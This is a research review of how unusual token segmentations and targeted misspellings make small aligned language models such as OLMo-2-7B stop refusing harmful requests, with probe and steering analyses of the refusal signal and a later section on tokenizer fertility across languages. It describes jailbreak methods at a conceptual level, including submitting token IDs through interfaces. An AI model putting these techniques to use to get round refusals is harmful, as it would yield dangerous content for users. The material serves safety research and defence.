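*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) gave a weaker hint two years earlier, when it tested random splitting as a defense. Some attacks append a string of nonsense that makes a model comply. If such strings depend on exact tokens, they should stop working when the tokenizer splits them differently. The defense partly worked. When the tokenizer skipped a random 40% of its merges, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% for Vicuna-7B and from 95% to 52% for Guanaco-7B, two early open chat models.

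For harmful requests with no nonsense attached, the same splitting moved Vicuna's rate of harmful answers from 6% to 11%, Guanaco's from 31% to 33%, and Falcon-7B's from 78% to 73%. Only Vicuna's change clearly indicates weaker refusal, and it is small. Guanaco and especially Falcon refused so little without the splitting that the test could hardly show a drop in refusals. Still, the paper concluded that models that refuse normally tokenized requests are worse at refusing when something disrupts the tokenization, and the later results support this.

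### Misspelled requests

Wolf and colleagues also replaced eight random characters in each of the 200 requests and let the tokenizer split the result as usual. OLMo's unsafe-response rate rose from 0.0% to 19.5%.

This is close to the 22.8% for random segmentations, but the similarity means little because eight changed characters and 21 to 40 extra tokens can't be compared on a common scale. A different number of substitutions would have given a different figure. Misspelling also changes the text, so the request may lose some of its meaning. On harmless instructions, misspelling lowered a score for word overlap in the models' answers by 0.20 to 0.25. Misspellings also tend to break words into more tokens, which may be part of why they weaken refusal, but the experiment can't separate this effect from the loss of meaning.

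The two weaknesses also vary separately across models. Selected segmentations worked about equally well against all three models in the table. With selected character substitutions, which Wolf and colleagues also tried, OLMo gave harmful answers to 50.0% of requests and Llama to 48.0%, but gemma to only 8.5%. The two searches differ in effort, so a model's rate under one shouldn't be compared with its rate under the other. But within each search the models can be compared, and gemma resists misspelling far better than the other two but resists resegmentation no better. If both attacks exploited a single weakness, we would expect gemma to resist both.

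Li, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, argue that misspellings work because they break safety-related words into pieces. They took HarmBench requests that five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters had refused, and misspelled them in ways chosen to fragment those words. On 80 to 100% of the requests, the model no longer began its answer with a refusal. Of these answers, 48% were harmful, ranging from 29 to 65% across the models. The rates vary by up to 18 percentage points depending on the judge used. Losing the opening refusal thus removes much of the protection, but not all of it, as one would expect if safety training works mainly on the first few tokens.

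Li and colleagues traced the disruption to the safety-related words. This is expected if refusal depends on token patterns, but it could also happen if the model refuses based on meaning, because misspelling a safety-related word makes it harder to recognize. A more informative experiment would keep the spelling intact and compare splits in the safety-related words with equally deep splits elsewhere in the request.

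### What the safety data leaves out

Li and colleagues also checked whether models get a chance to learn to refuse fragmented text. They scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. In a test on prompts known to be fragmented, their detector caught at least 99% of those altered as heavily as in the attacks. If the 30,000 examples are representative, probably fewer than about one in 10,000 prompts in these datasets are deliberately fragmented.

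The scan concerns prompts whose characters someone has altered. These datasets store text rather than tokens, so they can't contain alternative segmentations of unaltered text.

This absence alone doesn't explain why refusal weakens, because the harmless examples in the training mix are just as canonical as the harmful ones, yet instruction following carries over to split text fairly well. Refusal also carries over in part, or OLMo would have given many more harmful answers under random segmentation. Mismatched generalization may explain why refusal carries over less well, since pretraining text includes many word fragments and typing errors and the safety data is far smaller.

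Li and colleagues say the missing data is a necessary but not sufficient explanation, because adding fragmented prompts to the training using their method did not repair refusal selectively. They also scanned only public datasets. The companies that build the largest models don't publish their safety data, which may well include misspelled or broken-up requests.

### When models receive alternative segmentations

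Someone who types into a chat window can't choose the segmentation, because the tokenizer runs after they send the text. To submit a different segmentation, a person has to send the model a list of token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens in the vocabulary. Wolf and colleagues note that this is possible with models whose weights anyone can download and with programming interfaces that accept token IDs. People who have a model's weights can get around its refusals more directly, so the added risk is mainly in the interfaces. A provider could remove that risk by decoding the incoming tokens into text and tokenizing it again.

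Systems that train models often use token IDs directly. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes one for multi-step tasks. It sends the model token IDs and keeps the original IDs from the model's earlier turns, since converting them to text and back could change the sequence. If the model writes a word in an unusual segmentation, that segmentation stays in its context.

Models sometimes split text differently from the tokenizer on their own, but rarely. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) sampled 2,048 answers to arithmetic and school mathematics problems from each of four models in each of three settings, then decoded every answer and tokenized it again to see whether the tokens changed. They changed in up to 5.2% of answers to the school problems for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and in less than 0.4% of answers in every other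 case. An affected answer differed in 2.6 tokens on average, and the differences made up at most 0.08% of all sampled tokens. Most were words that the model had written in smaller pieces than the tokenizer would have used.

Wolf's team raised the safety implications of this in a research agenda, *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research*. Even a user who can't set the segmentation may lead a model to write unusual token sequences, which it then reads as it continues. A commenter on the agenda reported that up to 5% of tokens were non-canonical in some contexts, and that the rate seemed to fall as models got larger. The team replied that it had not seen this fall in its own measurements. Even at 5%, the unusual splits are scattered and far fewer than in the refusal tests, and they occur in the model's answer rather than in the request.

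Ordinary text can also be split unusually when it ends partway through what would normally be a single token, such as halfway through a word. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) studies prompts like this, where the model has to continue from a token that would rarely have appeared in that position during training. This probably matters little for refusal, because it affects only the last word and, in a chat, the model normally starts a new message instead of continuing the user's text.

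Ordinary users are most likely to encounter different segmentation when developers change a model's tokenizer after training. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that developers sometimes prune the vocabulary to make a model more efficient, or replace the tokenizer to better serve a new language or field. If the new tokenizer lacks a token that the old one had, it splits the affected words into smaller pieces for every user, even those without access to token IDs. Further training could accustom the model to the new splits, but if the training text is all harmless, it may restore comprehension without restoring refusal. The refusal tests described here all used models with their original vocabularies, so they don't show whether this happens.

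### Larger models and other languages

The models Wolf and colleagues tested have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and those in the other two studies with refusal rates have 4 to 8 billion, which is small by current standards. Wolf and colleagues' team wrote in their research agenda, *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research*, that they did not know whether the most capable models are sensitive to segmentation in the same way. The results for small models don't indicate whether larger models would refuse split requests more or less often. Larger models probably read split text better, which could help them recognize harmful requests but could also let them answer requests that a smaller model would have misread.

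The evidence on refusal is also in English. Ghosh and Jyothi noted in July 2026 that researchers had shown the effect of selected segmentations on refusal only for English. Their own tests in 27 languages measured accuracy on harmless tasks, and we can't infer the effect on refusal from those results. In Hungarian or Arabic, where changing the segmentation hurts comprehension more than in English, a model might refuse less often and still give fewer harmful answers, because it would misunderstand more of the requests.

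## Measurements inside the model: what happens to the refusal signal

When OLMo-2-7B answers a request that it would refuse under normal tokenization, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and still not refused. To find out which, researchers examine what the model computes between reading the prompt and writing the first word.

A language model first turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers, called its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in both Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B). In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both add their output to the position's vector, which is called its hidden state. Attention cannot use later tokens, so the last piece of a split word is the first position where the model can combine information from all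 the pieces.

### How early layers rebuild words

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama-2-7B puts split words back together. They took single-token words, cut them at random into two to five pieces, and gave them to the model with the 100 tokens that came before them in the original text. At each layer, they compared the hidden state at the word's last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. If the model rebuilds "cats" from "ca" + "ts", the hidden state at "ts" should be closest to the embedding of "cats". The match rate peaked at more than 80% in layer 15, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer.

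When a word contained a typo instead of an artificial split, the hidden state matched the correctly spelled word only about 40% of the time. A model therefore recovers a word more reliably from an unusual split than from a misspelling, even though both break the word into pieces.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to match. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state of the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model correctly repeated 64% of the words when the hidden state came from layers 5 to 7, but for 22.6% of the words it failed with the hidden state from every layer. Models can therefore also build a single representation of a word that is always split, though apparently not of every such word.

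Kaplan and colleagues examined each component separately to find out how the model rebuilds split words. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a two-token word attended strongly to the piece before it, but this attention then fell by up to 90%. The feed-forward networks took over the rebuilding a few layers later. When the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" + "ing" and deleted the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word, the match rate dropped from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random outputs had little effect.

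The model also uses the rebuilt word. Given the split name of a country, it named the right capital 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% when the researchers deleted random feed-forward outputs, and to 41% when they deleted those that resembled the country's name.

Kaplan and colleagues describe this as retrieving the word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter (2026) dispute that in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They used activation patching, which copies one component's output from one run of the model into another to see what changes. They paired words the model rebuilds well with words it rebuilds badly. Llama-2-7B, for example, rebuilds "poor" well from "po" + "or" but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" + "or". Across thousands of such pairs with the same last piece, copying the output of a single early attention layer moved the failed word 53% of the way toward the successful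 one. In pairs with the same first piece, copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the output of the feed-forward network in the same layer closed 53% of the gap.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested. As they scaled the feed-forward output up from zero, the rebuilt word improved smoothly, whereas they would expect a lookup to switch on at some threshold. If they are right, a word can be partly rebuilt, which may matter for refusal.

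How well the model recovers a split word depends on where the split falls. Busigin and Pinter compared the hidden states of split and intact words near the end of the model. In the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. For example, "ad" + "vanced" worked almost as well as "advanced", but after "advance" + "d" the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet". Failures like this could explain why a few splits cause much of the loss in comprehension.

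The early layers indicate whether a split will fail. A simple classifier using the hidden state after the first few layers of Llama-2-7B could tell apart one split from the best fifth and one from the worst fifth 94% of the time. The method needs an intact version of each word for comparison, so it works only for words that have their own token, and these results may not hold for words that are always split.

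Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied whole questions split into single characters. At each layer, they listed the five vocabulary tokens whose embeddings best matched the hidden state at each character. Their recovery score for layer ℓ is

$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

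where 𝒯 is the set of tokens in the question's canonical segmentation and 𝒫 is the set of all tokens on those lists. A score of 100% means that every canonical token appears somewhere. The table gives results for a set of easy science questions.

| Model | Highest recovery score of any layer | Accuracy, canonical | Accuracy, character level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | 93.3% |
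| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | 52.8% |

Qwen recovered the fewest tokens by this measure but lost the least accuracy, so a model's highest score is a poor guide to how well it copes. Qwen may rebuild words in a form that doesn't resemble its embeddings, which the score would miss. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models had higher scores in the early layers and lost less accuracy.

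Two interventions give stronger evidence that models depend on the recovered words. First, Yang and colleagues removed the part of the hidden state that points toward the recovered word, from a chosen layer onward. Accuracy fell substantially when they started in the early layers and hardly at all when they started in the late ones. Second, they stopped the characters of each word from attending to one another. Doing this in the early layers lowered both recovery and accuracy.

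In one example, the model was asked for the capital of France in a prompt split into single characters, and it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. When attention between the letters of "France" was blocked, the probability fell to 0.18, and most of the other likely answers were cities such as Rome, Berlin and Madrid. The model still processed the question as one about a capital city but no longer reliably identified the country.

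Recovery progressed similarly across the layers when Yang and colleagues split words at random instead of into characters. So by the middle layers, a model has usually rebuilt most of the words in a split request, probably including those that make it harmful. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that information about the individual tokens of multi-token words disappears from the hidden state in later layers. If this also happens with unusual splits, any part of the model that triggers refusal in the middle or late layers works mainly from the rebuilt words. That would be evidence against refusal depending directly on particular tokens.

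### Distance between segmentations

Rebuilding is imperfect, so two segmentations of the same prompt still produce different hidden states. Jain and colleagues measured the difference at the last token of the prompt, which has access to everything before it. With h⁰ as the hidden state for the canonical segmentation at layer ℓ and h^μ as the one for an alternative segmentation, the displacement is

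$$\mathbf{x}^{\mu}_{\ell} = \mathbf{h}^{\mu}_{\ell} - \mathbf{h}^{0}_{\ell}$$

The researchers averaged this vector over many segmentations and took the length of the average. If the alternatives scattered evenly around the canonical hidden state, the average would be close to zero, so a large value means resegmentation shifts the hidden state in a consistent direction. They also computed the variance, which measures how much the alternatives differ from one another.

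Jain and colleagues tested intermediate versions of OLMo-2-7B from across pretraining, using programming problems as prompts. As training went on, the average displacement shrank in every layer they show except the last, where it grew. Typing errors produced the same pattern. This suggests that the model learns to treat different segmentations more alike during most of its processing, and that the remaining differences show up most just before it chooses the next token.

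The growth in the last layer may be partly an artifact. Jain and colleagues note that layer 32 differs from layer 31 only by a normalization step, which rescales the hidden state. They measure displacement as an absolute length, so it can change simply because the hidden states change in size. Steger and colleagues avoid this by scaling both vectors to length 1 before subtracting.

*TokDrift* (2025) found a similar profile in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The study changed the names and spacing in computer code in ways that altered the tokens but not what the code does, then measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after the change. The similarity started near 0, rose in the middle layers and dropped again in the last. Cosine similarity ignores the vectors' lengths, so the result suggests that the drop at the end is not only an effect of rescaling. However,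 this is not a pure test of segmentation, because the text itself changed.

Wolf and colleagues took the same kind of measurement on harmful requests, using the chat version of OLMo-2-7B. They divided the squared length of the displacement by the squared length of the canonical hidden state, so 0 means no displacement and 1 means the displacement is as long as the canonical hidden state. The table gives averages at the last token of the prompt.

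| Requests and segmentation | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, random | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Harmful, random | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Harmful, selected to defeat refusal | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

At layer 16, the squared distance under random resegmentation was about twice as large for harmful requests as for harmless ones. This may be because the hidden state of a harmful request normally includes a strong refusal signal at this position, which harmless requests lack, and losing that signal causes a large shift. But the two sets of requests came from different collections and differ in wording and length, which could also explain the gap.

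Selected segmentations moved the hidden state about as far as random ones did in the first half of the network, and clearly further in the second half. But distance alone doesn't show what information the model has lost.

### The refusal and topic probes

To see what was lost, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes on the chat model's hidden states. Each probe classifies requests using a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. The refusal probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The topic probe sorts harmful requests into six groups: malware and other cyber topics, fraud and theft, misinformation, weapons, violence and self-harm, and everything else.

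The researchers trained both probes only on canonical prompts, then applied them unchanged to 63 other harmful requests in three kinds of segmentation. For each request, the random segmentations had the same depth as the selected ones.

| Segmentation | Refusal probe: labelled harmful | Topic probe: correct topic |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, same depth | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Selected to defeat refusal | 31.7% | 58.7% |

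The topic probe would be 35% accurate if it always guessed the largest group. Random splitting cut its margin over that baseline from 41 points to 22, and the refusal probe missed about 40% of the requests. Deep splitting therefore damages both kinds of information, as would be expected if the model were simply reading the request less well.

Selected segmentations lowered the refusal probe's accuracy by another 28.6 points at the same depth, but the topic probe's accuracy barely changed, with one more request classified correctly than under random splitting. The search therefore found segmentations that suppress the refusal signal without making the topic harder to detect. This makes sense, because the model has to represent the topic to give a detailed harmful answer.

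Wolf and colleagues also ran the opposite search, for segmentations that hide the topic. With these segmentations, the topic probe failed on 73.5% of the requests whose topic it had originally identified, while the refusal probe still labelled 90.5% of all the requests as harmful. Either probe can therefore fail while the other still mostly works. This result predates the correction of the chat format, so the exact figures may change.

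The topics are broad, however. A model could detect that a request is about malware but not whether the user wants to write it or remove it, much as the model with "France" masked still named a capital. So a model that keeps the topic but loses the refusal signal may have lost the part of the meaning that made the request harmful.

The "refusal probe" was trained to separate harmful from harmless requests, not refusals from other answers. Wolf and colleagues chose the name because earlier work found that the last position of the prompt encodes refusal rather than harmfulness. Their main results also come from layer 32, whose output the model turns directly into a choice of next token. The probe may therefore mostly detect whether the model is about to write "I cannot". If so, its failure shows only that the model is no longer about to refuse, which is already clear from its answers. The model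 could still represent the harm at an earlier position or layer. A separate harmfulness probe on the words of the request could test this.

It is also unclear whether the refusal signal is missing or only encoded differently. Wolf and colleagues argue that it is missing, because a newly trained probe did no better than the original on the chat model. But they trained the new probe on canonical prompts too, which for this model are the same data used to train the original, so it was bound to give the same result. A better test would be to train a probe on split requests and see whether it can separate harmful from harmless ones.

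The probe's readings partly track the model's behaviour. Under selected segmentations, the strength of the probe's "harmful" reading predicted which requests the model would answer harmfully. Given one request that the model answered harmfully and one that it didn't, this measure ranked the pair correctly 85% of the time. On the canonical versions of the same requests, it was correct 51 to 53% of the time, little better than chance. The probe can therefore detect the failure once it has happened but can't forecast it from the canonical version. These figures also come from before the correction.

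The match between the probe's labels and the model's answers is far from perfect. The probe labelled 68.3% of the requests in selected segmentations as harmless, while the model gave harmful answers to only 40.0% of the larger set of 200. So the model probably refused or gave a useless answer in many cases where the probe found no refusal signal.

These results fit neither of the two simple explanations of refusal. The refusal signal can survive some changes to the tokens. In an earlier run, the refusal probe was still 98.7% accurate after one or two splits, although those splits may have missed the words that mattered. But the signal weakens before comprehension does, since selected segmentations lowered the refusal probe's accuracy further but not the topic probe's.

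A third possibility is that refusal depends on rebuilt words, but a partly rebuilt word might be enough for the model to identify the topic and not enough to trigger a refusal. Busigin and Pinter's finding that rebuilding is gradual makes this plausible, but the study of refusal didn't measure how well the model had rebuilt each word.

The sample is also small, at 63 requests. The 28.6-point drop in the refusal probe is too large to attribute to chance, but a real 10-point drop in the topic probe could easily have gone undetected. The topic is therefore much less affected than the refusal signal, but we can't say it is unaffected.

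### Adding the refusal signal back

A probe shows that information is present in the hidden state, but the model may not use it. Wolf and colleagues tested whether the missing refusal signal causes the failures by restoring it and checking whether the model refused again.

They used a method from Arditi and others, who found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the space of hidden states. (Whether that direction is the same in other languages is a separate question.) To find it, researchers average the hidden states of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

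$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{h}(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \mathbf{h}(x)$$

Here H is the set of harmful prompts, B is the set of harmless prompts, and **h**(x) is the hidden state for prompt x. Features common to both sets, such as the chat format, largely cancel out, leaving the average difference between requests the model refuses and requests it answers.

Wolf and colleagues computed this direction at layer 16 from canonical prompts. While the model processed a split request, they added the direction to the hidden state:

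$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \frac{\mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert}$$

They set the strength α to the average amount of this direction in canonical harmful prompts and applied it from the last token of the prompt onward.

The test used the 80 selected segmentations that had produced a harmful answer. The table shows the results for the refusal direction and for a random direction of the same length.

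| Added to the hidden state | Refused | Answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 78.7% | 5.0% |
| Random direction | 0% | 92.5% |

The comparison with the random direction shows that not every push of this size makes the model refuse. Refusals also became more common as the push got stronger. In an earlier run, the model refused 15.0% of the requests at half strength, 76.1% at full strength and all of them at double strength.

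Wolf and colleagues conclude that selected segmentations leave the later steps of refusal intact but fail to activate them. The experiment supports this well for OLMo-2-7B, because adding the refusal signal would not have helped if splitting had broken the model's ability to turn that signal into a refusal.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether the model still recognizes the harm, because the same push at full strength also made the model refuse 55.0% of harmless requests. A push that strong can produce a refusal regardless of what the request means. The model refused harmful requests more often, so they may have kept some trace of the original signal. But this comparison combines two different runs, and the harmful and harmless requests may differ in other ways.

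It is also unclear where the signal gets lost. The early layers may fail to rebuild the words correctly, or the information from those words may get lost later, on its way to the end of the prompt. Activation patching could separate the two. Researchers could run the same request in both segmentations, copy the hidden states of its harmful words from the canonical run into the split run, and see whether the model refuses. If it did, badly rebuilt words would be the likely cause. If it still answered, the problem would be at a later step or in other parts of the request.

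The effect on the refusal signal may also differ between models. Wolf and colleagues ran the probes and the steering test only on OLMo-2-7B, which reads split text less reliably than many other models. Llama-3.2-3B and gemma-3-4b also stop refusing under selected segmentations, but nobody has checked whether their refusal signal fades similarly. We would expect random splitting to weaken the signal less in a model that rebuilds words more completely, though a search might still find segmentations that suppress it. After suitable retraining of OLMo-2-7B, the original probe classifies most selected segmentations as harmful, so the weakness is not permanent.

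## Tokenizer studies: how morphologically rich languages are split

The refusal tests described so far used English, which tokenizers split very little. In many other languages, even the canonical segmentation breaks most words into pieces. Tokenizer studies have found several causes besides complex word structure, including some unrelated to morphology.

### How many tokens languages need

*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) measured fertility on FLORES-200, a set of sentences with translations in about 200 languages. *Morphemes Without Borders* (Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues, 2026) measured it on formal Arabic texts in which linguists have marked the morphemes. The table gives fertility in tokens per word. The English and Nepali figures come from the same sentences, but the Arabic figures don't, so the Arabic figures are best compared only with each other.

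| Tokenizer | English | Nepali | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.24 | 6.98 | 4.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 3.76 | 2.15 |
| Qwen (2.5 for English and Nepali, 3 for Arabic) | 1.26 | 6.57 | 2.11 |

All four tokenizers use about one and a quarter tokens per English word, but GPT-4's uses three times as many tokens for Nepali as GPT-4o's. A tokenizer can also be efficient in one language and inefficient in another. Qwen's splits Arabic about as finely as Llama 3's, but it splits Nepali much more finely.

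For Turkish, *TabiBERT* (2025) compares several tokenizers on a million web pages. mmBERT's multilingual tokenizer has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet its fertility was 41% higher than that of a Turkish tokenizer with about 50,000. Sharing a vocabulary with many other languages therefore splits Turkish words into more pieces, though this gap is far smaller than the threefold one for Nepali.

Fertility, the number of tokens per word, can exaggerate the difference between languages. If a tokenizer gives each morpheme of the Turkish word "evlerimizden" one token and each word of its English translation, "from our houses", one token, the Turkish has a fertility of 4 and the English a fertility of 1. But the Turkish uses only one more token in total, 4 instead of 3. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting all the tokens that Qwen3's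 tokenizer needs for the same content in 111 languages. Odia, a language of eastern India, took about ten times as many tokens as English, and Hindi took more than four times as many.

Qwen's tokenizer splits some languages, including Tamil and Telugu, almost into single characters. For an average Tamil sentence, Ghosh and Jyothi counted about 10¹⁰ valid segmentations with Qwen3's tokenizer and 10⁷² with Gemma 3's. For Telugu, the counts were about 10¹⁷ and 10⁵⁶. In the Tamil sentence, 33 two-way choices are enough to produce 10¹⁰ segmentations. Almost everywhere else in that sentence, Qwen3's canonical segmentation is already as fine as its vocabulary allows.

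### Why some languages need more tokens

Tokenizers that start from bytes need more units per character for some scripts than for others. In UTF-8, the standard text encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter takes two, and a character in Tamil or Devanagari (the script of Hindi and Nepali) takes three. BPE therefore needs two merges to build one Devanagari character, and it makes them only if the character is frequent enough in its training text. GPT-2's tokenizer averages 1.66 bytes per token on the Nepali sentences, or roughly half a character. Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian mostly use one-byte Latin letters, with a few two-byte ones such as "ş" and "ö", so the encoding makes little difference to them. It matters somewhat more for Kazakh, which mainly uses Cyrillic.

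Mehta and colleagues found that a language's script predicted its token count better than how well-resourced the language was. Hindi has plenty of text, but its token count is far higher than that of many Latin-script languages with much less text. Dixit and Dixit (2026), in *The Script Tax*, tried to separate script from language by comparing the same sentences in two writing systems. Two older multilingual models used about 6.8 tokens per word in one system and 2.1 to 2.35 in the other. But converting the text from one system to the other and back introduced about 31 errors per 100 characters, so the two versions may not have been equivalent.

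Another cause is a rule that the tokenizer applies before any merging. Most tokenizers first cut text into chunks, usually words, and BPE merges only within a chunk. GPT-2's rule defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. In Devanagari and related scripts, most vowels are signs attached to a consonant, and the Unicode standard classifies these signs as marks, not letters. The rule therefore cuts a word at every vowel sign. The Nepali word "nepālī" consists of three consonants and three vowel signs, so it becomes six chunks, and BPE can never join them. If P(s) is the list of chunks for a text s and T(s) the final list of tokens, then

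$$|T(s)| \geq |P(s)|$$

however much text the tokenizer learns from. For Nepali, Regmi and colleagues calculate that this minimum is 4.67 tokens per word. If the rule also accepts marks as parts of words, the minimum falls to 1.14. (Llama 3 gets below 4.67 because its rule is slightly looser and lets a vowel sign join the letters after it.)

To test this, Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenizers on the same text, half in English and half in another language, and changed only this rule. Fertility fell from 4.78 to 1.58 in Nepali, from 3.36 to 1.32 in Hindi and from 6.85 to 1.77 in Tamil. English fertility rose by about 2%, because whole words from the other language took up places in the vocabulary. Regmi and colleagues found the letters-only rule in 63.3% of the 1,345 popular text-generation models whose tokenizers they classified.

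The rule doesn't affect ordinary text in Latin or Cyrillic script, so it can't explain high fertility in Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian or Kazakh. It barely affects Arabic written without vowel marks, as it usually is. With the marks, as in scripture and poetry, the rule cut a sample Arabic sentence into 6.5 times as many chunks.

In the same experiments, more Nepali training text helped much more with the better rule than with the letters-only rule. When Regmi and colleagues raised the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95%, fertility changed by 33.9% with the better rule and 1.7% with the letters-only rule. DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer has the better rule but still needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to a lack of Devanagari in its training text.

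Qwen's near-character splitting of Nepali probably comes from both the letters-only rule and missing vocabulary. The rule alone forces at least 4.67 tokens per Nepali word, but Qwen2.5 uses 6.57, so its vocabulary must also lack many Nepali pieces. Tamil and Telugu also have vowel signs, so the rule may help explain how they are split. It can't explain why Qwen's tokenizer also splits Armenian almost into characters, because Armenian writes its vowels as letters. A lack of Armenian training text is a more likely cause.

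Morphology also raises fertility. A Turkish noun has many more forms than an English one, so each form is rarer and BPE is less likely to give it its own token. The Arabic texts that Alakeel and colleagues used allow a rough estimate of how much word structure can explain. They contain 292,552 words and 526,745 morphemes, or 1.8 morphemes per word, so a tokenizer with exactly one token per morpheme would have a fertility of 1.8. GPT-4o's tokenizer is at that level, while GPT-4's uses more than twice as many tokens, an excess that the number of morphemes can't explain.

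Morphology also can't explain the 41% gap between the two Turkish tokenizers, since both split the same words. It may help explain why Turkish has higher fertility than English with either tokenizer. But none of these studies varied morphology while keeping the script and the amount of training text the same, so the separate effect of morphology is unknown.

### Few tokens and good boundaries

Fertility ignores where the cuts fall, so researchers also compare them with known morpheme boundaries. If B is the set of morpheme boundaries inside a word and B̂ is the set of cuts the tokenizer makes, then

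$$P = \frac{|B \cap \hat{B}|}{|\hat{B}|}, \qquad R = \frac{|B \cap \hat{B}|}{|B|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision (P) is the share of the tokenizer's cuts that fall on a morpheme boundary, and recall (R) is the share of morpheme boundaries that it cuts. The boundary F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

*SuTRA* (Rathore, Gole and colleagues, 2026) presents a tokenizer for three Indian languages. One of its examples is the Hindi word "kavitāvalī", meaning a collection of poems, which the reference segmentation splits into "kavi" + "tā" + "valī". BPE splits it into "kavitā" + "valī", which matches the second boundary but misses the first. Its precision is therefore 1/1 and its recall 1/2, giving an F1 of 0.67. The missing boundary may do no harm, because "kavitā" is the ordinary Hindi word for a poem.

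Two segmentations with the same number of tokens can have very different F1 scores. "Ev" + "ler" + "imiz" + "den" scores 1, while "evl" + "eri" + "miz" + "den" scores 0.33 because only its last cut is on a morpheme boundary.

The same pattern appears in Arabic across an entire collection of texts. The last column of the table gives the share of morphemes that stay whole inside a token. Farasa is a program that splits Arabic words into morphemes, and the other rows list language model tokenizers.

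| | Tokens per word | Precision | Recall | Boundary F1 | Morphemes kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 1.24 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 8.4% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 17.2% | 56.4% |
| Fanar | 1.91 | 18.0% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3 | 2.11 | 24.0% | 33.2% | 27.8% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 18.8% | 27.2% | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 23.1% | 85.2% | 36.3% | 33.0% |
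| Farasa | 1.74 | 98.9% | 91.9% | 95.3% | 99.3% |

GPT-4o's tokenizer and Farasa split words into almost the same number of pieces, but 98.9% of Farasa's cuts are on morpheme boundaries, compared with 17.6% of GPT-4o's. ALLaM, an Arabic model, has the lowest fertility and boundary F1. It rarely cuts words, so it misses nearly every boundary but keeps most morphemes whole.

Boundary F1 can also be misleading. GPT-4's tokenizer keeps the fewest morphemes whole of the six, but it has the best score because it cuts words in so many places that it hits most morpheme boundaries by accident.

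Fanar's tokenizer is the only one in the table whose developers built it to respect morphemes. It uses more tokens than GPT-4o's but fewer than Llama 3's, even though a morpheme-aware design might be expected to need more than an ordinary one. Its F1 for morpheme boundaries is lower than Llama 3's on these formal texts and only slightly higher on Egyptian Arabic (30.2% against 28.6%). A tokenizer designed to respect morphemes can therefore still place few of its cuts between them.

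### How morpheme-aware tokenizers work

SuTRA changes how BPE chooses merges. It first groups each consonant with its vowel signs so that no later step can separate them. It then looks up morpheme boundaries in a dictionary of about 560,000 Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati words. For words that aren't in the dictionary, a small neural network predicts the boundaries.

Ordinary BPE would then merge the most frequent pair. SuTRA instead merges the pair with the highest score

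$$S(a,b) = f(a,b)\left(1 - \frac{\chi(a,b)}{f(a,b)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where f is how often the pair occurs and χ is how often merging it would cross a morpheme boundary. The exponent γ sets the strength of the penalty and falls from 4 to 0 during training.

Suppose one pair occurs 1,000 times and never crosses a boundary, while another occurs 1,200 times and crosses one a fifth of the time. At the start, the second pair scores only 1,200 × 0.8⁴, or about 490, so SuTRA merges the first. At the end, γ is 0, which removes the penalty, so the second pair would score 1,200 and be merged first. SuTRA therefore builds roots and endings first and joins them into frequent whole words later. Once it has learned its merges, it splits new text as BPE does, without the dictionary.

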